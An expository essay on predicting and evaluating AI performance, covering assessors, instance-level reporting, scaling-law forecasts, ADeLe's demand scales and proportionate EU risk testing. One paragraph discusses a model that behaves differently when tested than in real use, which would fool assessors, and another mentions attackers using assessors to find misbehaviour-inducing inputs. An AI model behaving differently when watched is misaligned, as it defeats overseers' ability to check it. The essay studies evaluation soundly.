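Zhou and colleagues argue that predictability should take priority over performance because other things people want from AI depend on it. A human driver can take over from a self-driving car in difficult conditions only if they know early enough that those conditions are coming. Courts deciding who is liable for an accident have to ask whether anyone could have foreseen it. Users who cannot tell when a system works will trust it too much or too little.

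The choice depends on how much harm a failure does, as it does with wrong answers and declined ones, so the stronger claim holds only where failures do enough harm. For example, one car might safely complete 500 of every 1,000 journeys, and its owner knows in advance which 500. Another might complete 990, but nobody can tell which ten will end in a crash. If a safe journey is worth 1 and a journey not taken is worth 0, the second car is better unless each crash does more harm than 49 safe journeys do good. Any serious crash does more harm than that, so the first car is the better choice.

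Taken literally, the claim also has an absurd consequence, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. Zhou and colleagues raise this problem and answer that developers should look for the best balance between validity and predictability. The validity envelope includes that balance by requiring a minimum validity, so a system that always fails has no envelope. On PredictaBoard, no question would be accepted for such a system at any of the tolerances used. These replies work, but they support a more modest claim, that what matters is how much a system can do predictably well.

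The complaints example shows how easily a measure of predictability alone can mislead. Zhou and colleagues define predictability there as the chance that the best predictor correctly anticipates whether the classifier will be right. They give a value of 70% for the classifier that always picks the fourth department and 20% for one that picks at random. These values do not fit the definition. Both classifiers are usually wrong, so a predictor that always forecast failure would be right 85% of the time about the first and 80% about the second. The correct values would make two nearly useless systems look quite predictable.

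A more practical difficulty is that an assessor learns from past results. If nobody has tested car A in snow, its record is little help in predicting how it will handle there. Pacchiardi and colleagues applied assessors trained on MMLU-Pro to BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The results were worse, and different pairs of model and assessor performed best.

Better features can reduce this loss. Zhou and colleagues report results for 15 language models on questions from 20 benchmarks. Assessors that used a general numerical summary of each question's text had an average AUROC of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on unfamiliar ones. Assessors that used ratings of the abilities each question demands scored 0.84 and 0.81. These figures are well above PredictaBoard's, although the questions were different. The unfamiliar tasks were still benchmark questions, however, and real use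 can differ from testing in other ways. Rejecting any request that looks unlike the test data is a further safeguard, but it makes the system less useful.

Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that assessors also carry risks. Users may mistake a safer system for a safe one, and attackers could use an assessor to find the inputs that make a model misbehave. They expect the benefits to outweigh these risks, partly because safety researchers could find and fix the same weaknesses before release, but they did not test this.

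The hardest case is a model that behaves differently when people are testing it. Its assessor would learn from the test behaviour and predict the same behaviour in real use. PredictaBoard's ban on reading answers stops a model from misleading the assessor with a persuasive answer, but it does not help here because the assessor still learns from the same test results. Zhou and colleagues list whether predictability survives deployment among the big challenges for the coming years. Their general formula allows predictors to use the whole history of a system's results, including those from real use, so an assessor could keep learning after release. But someone would have to keep checking whether the system's real answers were right, and the assessor would still miss the first failures of a new kind.

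## Evaluation that explains and predicts results

Assessors learn from a system's results on individual questions, which researchers seldom publish. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, published in *Science*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) cite an analysis which found that only 4% of papers at top AI venues reported their evaluation results in full. They argue that researchers should publish full results instead of relying on averages alone.

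### What an average score leaves out

Their first example is a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. A breakdown of its errors showed that it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin but only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. An average also gives each task a weight, and researchers rarely explain the weights they choose. The leaderboard for BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, gives understanding sports the same weight as reasoning about causes.

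Breaking down results can also show that a system gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. One image classifier was excellent at telling ships from horses but relied on the background or on watermarks naming the picture's source. In breast cancer screening, an AI system did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that looked only at the averages might replace its radiologists and miss those cancers.

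Burnell and colleagues ask for four changes:

1. Researchers should break down results by the features that affect performance, or that they expect to, and explain how they calculated any average.
2. Benchmark designers should test specific capabilities, vary the important features systematically and label each instance with them.
3. Researchers should release every result they recorded for every instance.
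4. They should also release information about the test instances, including the labels, so that others can do their own analyses.

The third change would help even if nobody labelled anything, because other researchers could work out the features later. Labelling takes a lot of work, and deciding what to label takes expertise. Small groups of results can also be misleading. If researchers divided 1,000 questions by three features with five levels each, they would have 125 groups of eight questions. A system with a 75% chance of success on every question would score 50% or less in about 14 groups by chance. Burnell and colleagues recommend using large and varied benchmarks, choosing the important features in advance, and correcting the statistics for the number of comparisons.

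Releasing test questions also risks letting later models train on them and score higher without being more capable. The article allows exceptions for privacy and practical constraints, and this risk may have to justify one.

Researchers also have reasons to keep their results private. Preparing data for release earns them little credit, and others may find flaws in it or publish further analyses before they do. Burnell and colleagues therefore want journals and funders to encourage or require release. But their co-author Melanie Mitchell acknowledged in the Santa Fe Institute's *Study rethinking how we report AI research* that new publication rules have limited effect when companies do most of the development. She suggested that regulatory approval, like that for medical products, might be the next step.

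### From performance to capability

Even a detailed breakdown describes only how a system did on one set of instances. *Capability-oriented evaluation* infers a system's abilities and compares them with what each instance demands. John Burden, in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), uses mazes to explain the difference. If testers add many easy mazes, an agent's success rate rises, but a good estimate of its maze-solving ability stays the same.

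*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) puts an agent's ability and a task's demand on the same scale. For example, an agent with a navigation ability of 20 metres does very well when a reward is much closer than that, has a roughly even chance of success at about 20 metres, and fails when the reward is much further away.

Burnell, Burden and colleagues, in *Not a Number* (2022), tested the approach on the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition in which AI agents searched a virtual arena for rewards. Schellaert was not an author, though the self-driving car example in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* comes from this paper. The researchers took the results of 68 agents on 99 of the simplest tasks, which required reaching a reward in an open space. For each task they recorded three features that should affect difficulty: the reward's size, its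 distance, and whether it was in front of or behind the agent. They also recorded two that should not, the reward's colour and whether it was on the left or the right.

Two agents, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar success rates. Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close, so a user would know when to rely on it. Sparklemotion's failures weren't clearly related to the reward's size or distance. But it did much better when the reward was on one side than on the other. The side should have been irrelevant, but it explained some of the agent's apparently random behaviour.

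The researchers then used three-quarters of the results to predict the rest, producing the forecasts mentioned earlier. Using the reward's size, distance and position as well as each agent's own success rate improved the Brier score by one-eighth, to 0.154. Adding the other features lowered it only to 0.148.

The share of wrong forecasts fell further, from 33.6% to 20.6%, but this comparison seems to exaggerate the gain. Judging from the figures, the forecasts based on averages were probably random guesses that predicted success as often as each agent succeeded. For an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, such guesses are wrong 42% of the time, whereas always predicting success is wrong only 30%.

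The researchers also calculated an overall capability score, which gives every combination of features equal weight, no matter how many tasks have that combination. The score had a correlation of 0.96 with the ordinary success rate, so the success rate worked almost as well for comparing these agents. The two measures would differ more on a test with a very uneven mix of easy and hard tasks.

### Forecasting systems that nobody has built

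Schellaert, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *A Proposal for Scaling the Scaling Laws*, wanted to use instance-level results to forecast future systems. A *scaling law* is a formula that relates a system's performance to quantities such as its number of parameters or the size of its training data. Developers use such laws to decide what to build next. Schellaert and colleagues argue that the forecasts often fail because they reduce the system to one or two numbers and its results to an average. Their alternative has three steps:

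1. Collect a record of each system's score on each instance, together with a description of the system, such as its size and whether its training included human feedback.
2. Train an assessor to predict the score from the instance and the description of the system.
3. Describe a system that does not yet exist, use the assessor to predict its score on every instance in a benchmark, and average the predictions.

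The formula they give for the third step uses the most likely score on each instance, which can produce large errors when answers are scored only as right or wrong. If the planned system had a 60% chance of success on every question, the most likely result for each would be a right answer, so the formula would forecast a score of 100%. Averaging the probabilities would give the correct forecast of 60%.

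To show why averages can mislead, they made up results for ten systems of increasing size on 1,000 instances. The instances fall into two subgroups. For a program that judges the sentiment of texts, these could be texts in standard English and texts in African-American Vernacular English, which may be rarer in its training data. Scores rise with size in both subgroups, but at different rates.

A simpler example shows the effect. Suppose the subgroups are equally large, and each step up in size adds 0.14 to the score on standard English and 0.04 to the score on the other variety. The seventh system scores 0.98 and 0.28, an average of 0.63. The average has risen by 0.09 at each step, so a straight line predicts 0.90 for the tenth system. But no score can exceed 1, and the score on standard English has almost reached that limit. The tenth system scores 1.00 and 0.40, an average of only 0.70.

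In the paper, a small neural network trained on the individual scores of the seven smallest systems correctly predicted the performance of the three largest, which a curve fitted to the averages could not do. But the researchers helped the network considerably by telling it which subgroup each instance belonged to and limiting its predictions to between 0 and 1. Real subgroups are rarely so distinct and may not have been identified. Schellaert and colleagues acknowledge that their example is exaggerated, and that predicting a change of trend requires careful assumptions if the data do not yet contain one.

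Real averages have also been fairly predictable. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) used training computation to forecast the scores of models of 36 sizes on two large benchmarks. Forecasts for models with ten times as much computation were off by an average of 6 percentage points. The forecasts used an S-shaped curve, which levels off near the top and so allows for a limit on the whole benchmark, but not for one that a single subgroup reaches early. Individual tasks were harder to forecast. The error was below 10% for over half of them but much larger for some.

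These results weaken the case against averages for some purposes. A company deciding whether to pay for a larger model may need only a rough forecast of its overall score, and errors on different tasks partly cancel out in an average. This doesn't help someone who wants to use the model for one particular task.

Other researchers have improved on simple scaling laws. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), report that the standard formulas for a model's error in predicting text do not accurately forecast its performance on tasks, so they forecast that performance in two steps. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), use about 100 public models instead of training a new series.

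Schellaert later tested instance-level prediction on real results instead of invented data. His 2025 article *Analysing the Predictability of Language Model Performance* found that assessors predicted language models' scores on more than 100 BIG-bench tasks better than the models' own confidence did. In the earlier data-wrangling study, GPT-3's confidence had been slightly more accurate than the assessor. The newer result strengthens the case for the second step of the proposal. The third step is harder because it requires predictions about systems unlike any in the records.

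### ADeLe: comparing abilities with demands

The fullest test of capability-oriented evaluation so far is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced it in a 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and *Nature* published the study in April 2026. Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* lists 26 authors for the *Nature* version, and Schellaert is not among them. He is connected to the work indirectly, since ADeLe uses assessors, which he helped to introduce, and a co-author thanked him for comments on a draft of the explanatory post *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*.

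ADeLe rates every question on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. A rubric for each scale describes the levels from 0 to 5 and above, with three examples of each level. In one famous puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the solver has to predict where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities.

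GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, the researchers had five people rate a sample and reach a consensus. The correlation between that consensus and GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.86 across the scales.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. To estimate it, the researchers use only questions on which no other demand is rated higher than the one on that scale. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. Together, a model's abilities form a profile that can explain individual failures. A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question demands level 4 on the second scale and the system's ability there is only 2.

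The ratings also show what benchmarks measure. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also draws considerably on several other abilities. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of difficulty that they can't distinguish well between levels of ability. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another because the second is much more demanding. This may explain some of the disagreement over whether language models can reason.

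ADeLe is also the source of the ability ratings that, as described earlier, made assessors more accurate on unfamiliar tasks. The assessor used the 18 ratings plus a measure of how hard it is to guess the answer. Zhou and colleagues compared it with the one that used a numerical summary of the text, and also with a Llama model that they had trained to predict success from the text itself. They tested all three on entirely new benchmarks as well. The table gives average AUROC across 15 models, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

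| Basis of the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe's ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Numerical summary of the text | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Llama model reading the text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

ADeLe's advantage grows as the questions become less familiar, which is when users most need a prediction. Once the ratings existed, training the ADeLe assessor took four seconds on an ordinary processor, while training the Llama model took 300 hours on a specialised chip. But ADeLe's predictions got much worse on new benchmarks for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, compared with a fall from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o.

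The Universitat Politècnica de València's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI* (2026) says the study's predictions had "around 90% accuracy" on new tasks, and Microsoft gives about 88% for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. How good these figures are depends on how often the models succeed. In the preprint, someone who always predicted success would have been right 71% of the time for GPT-4o and 84% for o1, because that is how often the models answered correctly. An accuracy of 90% would be a large improvement on that for GPT-4o but a small one for o1.

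These percentages may also not be measures of accuracy. The preprint measures the quality of its predictions by AUROC, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama-3.1-405B on familiar tasks. AUROC can differ a good deal from the share of correct predictions.

The explanations are less certain than the predictions. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the measures predict success almost as well as all 19, so good predictions do not prove that all 18 scales describe separate abilities. Many questions that demand a lot of one ability also demand a lot of another. The researchers used existing benchmark questions. Changing one demand at a time would have been a stronger test of what causes a failure.

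ADeLe also has too few very hard questions to measure the best models well. To fit its curves, the researchers assume that every model fails at level 20, far harder than any question they have, and give this assumption half the total weight. The ability estimates for the strongest models therefore depend partly on this assumption. The researchers propose a second set of rubrics for questions above level 5, which will be even more necessary for measuring newer models than it was for o1. The current version covers only text and measures capabilities, not tendencies. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) addresses how to measure tendencies.

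### How much testing a regulator can require

Detailed evaluation can be expensive, and regulators have to decide how much of it to require. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has obliged providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. EU law also requires a regulator's demands to be proportionate to their purpose. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) sets out what this could mean for AI testing. Schellaert, by then at the European AI Office, co-wrote it in a personal capacity. Knowledge4Policy states that the article does not represent the office's views or commit it to anything.

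The legal principle has three parts. An evaluation is *suitable* if it provides enough information about the risk in question. It is *necessary* if no less burdensome evaluation would be at least as informative. *Balancing* then means checking that the burden is not clearly out of proportion to the information. Suppose, for illustration, that testers could score how informative each test is, and that the minimum for suitability is 40:

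| Test | Information | Burden | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1 | Unsuitable, because it reveals too little |
| B | 60 | 5 | Suitable and necessary |
| C | 60 | 9 | Unnecessary, because B is as informative and less burdensome |
| D | 80 | 20 | Suitable and necessary, because nothing cheaper is as informative |

The regulator would have to choose between B and D by balancing, that is, by judging whether the extra information justifies four times the burden. That judgment would depend on how dangerous the model seems, how certain that estimate is, and how much the provider can afford. The burden includes intrusion as well as money, for instance if testers need access to sensitive parts of the model.

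Mougan and colleagues judge how informative a test is by four criteria: whether it reflects real conditions, detects meaningful changes in performance, concerns the particular risk, and follows sound methods of measurement. ADeLe's ratings could help with the second and third, since they show whether a benchmark covers a wide enough range of difficulty and which other abilities it demands.

The article recommends starting with cheap tests and using more demanding ones only if the results are unclear or suggest a higher risk. Its example is a criminal who uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown security flaws in public software. A regulator could first require HonestCyberEval, a cheap test that shows the model the section of code containing a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed without it, but success is only a weak sign of danger. If the regulator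 saw signs of higher risk, it could require BountyBench, which is closer to the work of security experts but harder to set up. CyberGym covers more flaws and more kinds of flaws, and appears to be the most expensive of the three.

This approach assumes that when a model fails a simplified task, that is good evidence it would fail the real one. The 2024 study of larger language models, which Schellaert co-wrote, gives some reason for caution, because it found that models fail easy questions while solving harder ones. The inference is safer for HonestCyberEval, which keeps the same kind of task and makes it easier by giving the model help, but a model may still fail because of how testers worded the prompt. Mougan and colleagues require a convincing and unambiguous failure before testing stops. They add that, under the EU's precautionary principle, the need for adequate confidence should be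 given considerable weight when balanced against the burden of further tests.

Mougan and colleagues leave the most difficult measurements to future research. Nobody has established how much information makes a test suitable, or how to reduce the burden without losing information. It is also unclear when two tests are equally informative. One may provide more information about one aspect of a risk and less about another, so a single score like the one in the table is too simple. Where evidence is lacking, the regulator has to make a value judgement. To give regulators more evidence, Mougan and colleagues ask researchers who develop tests to document how effective and how burdensome they are compared with the alternatives.
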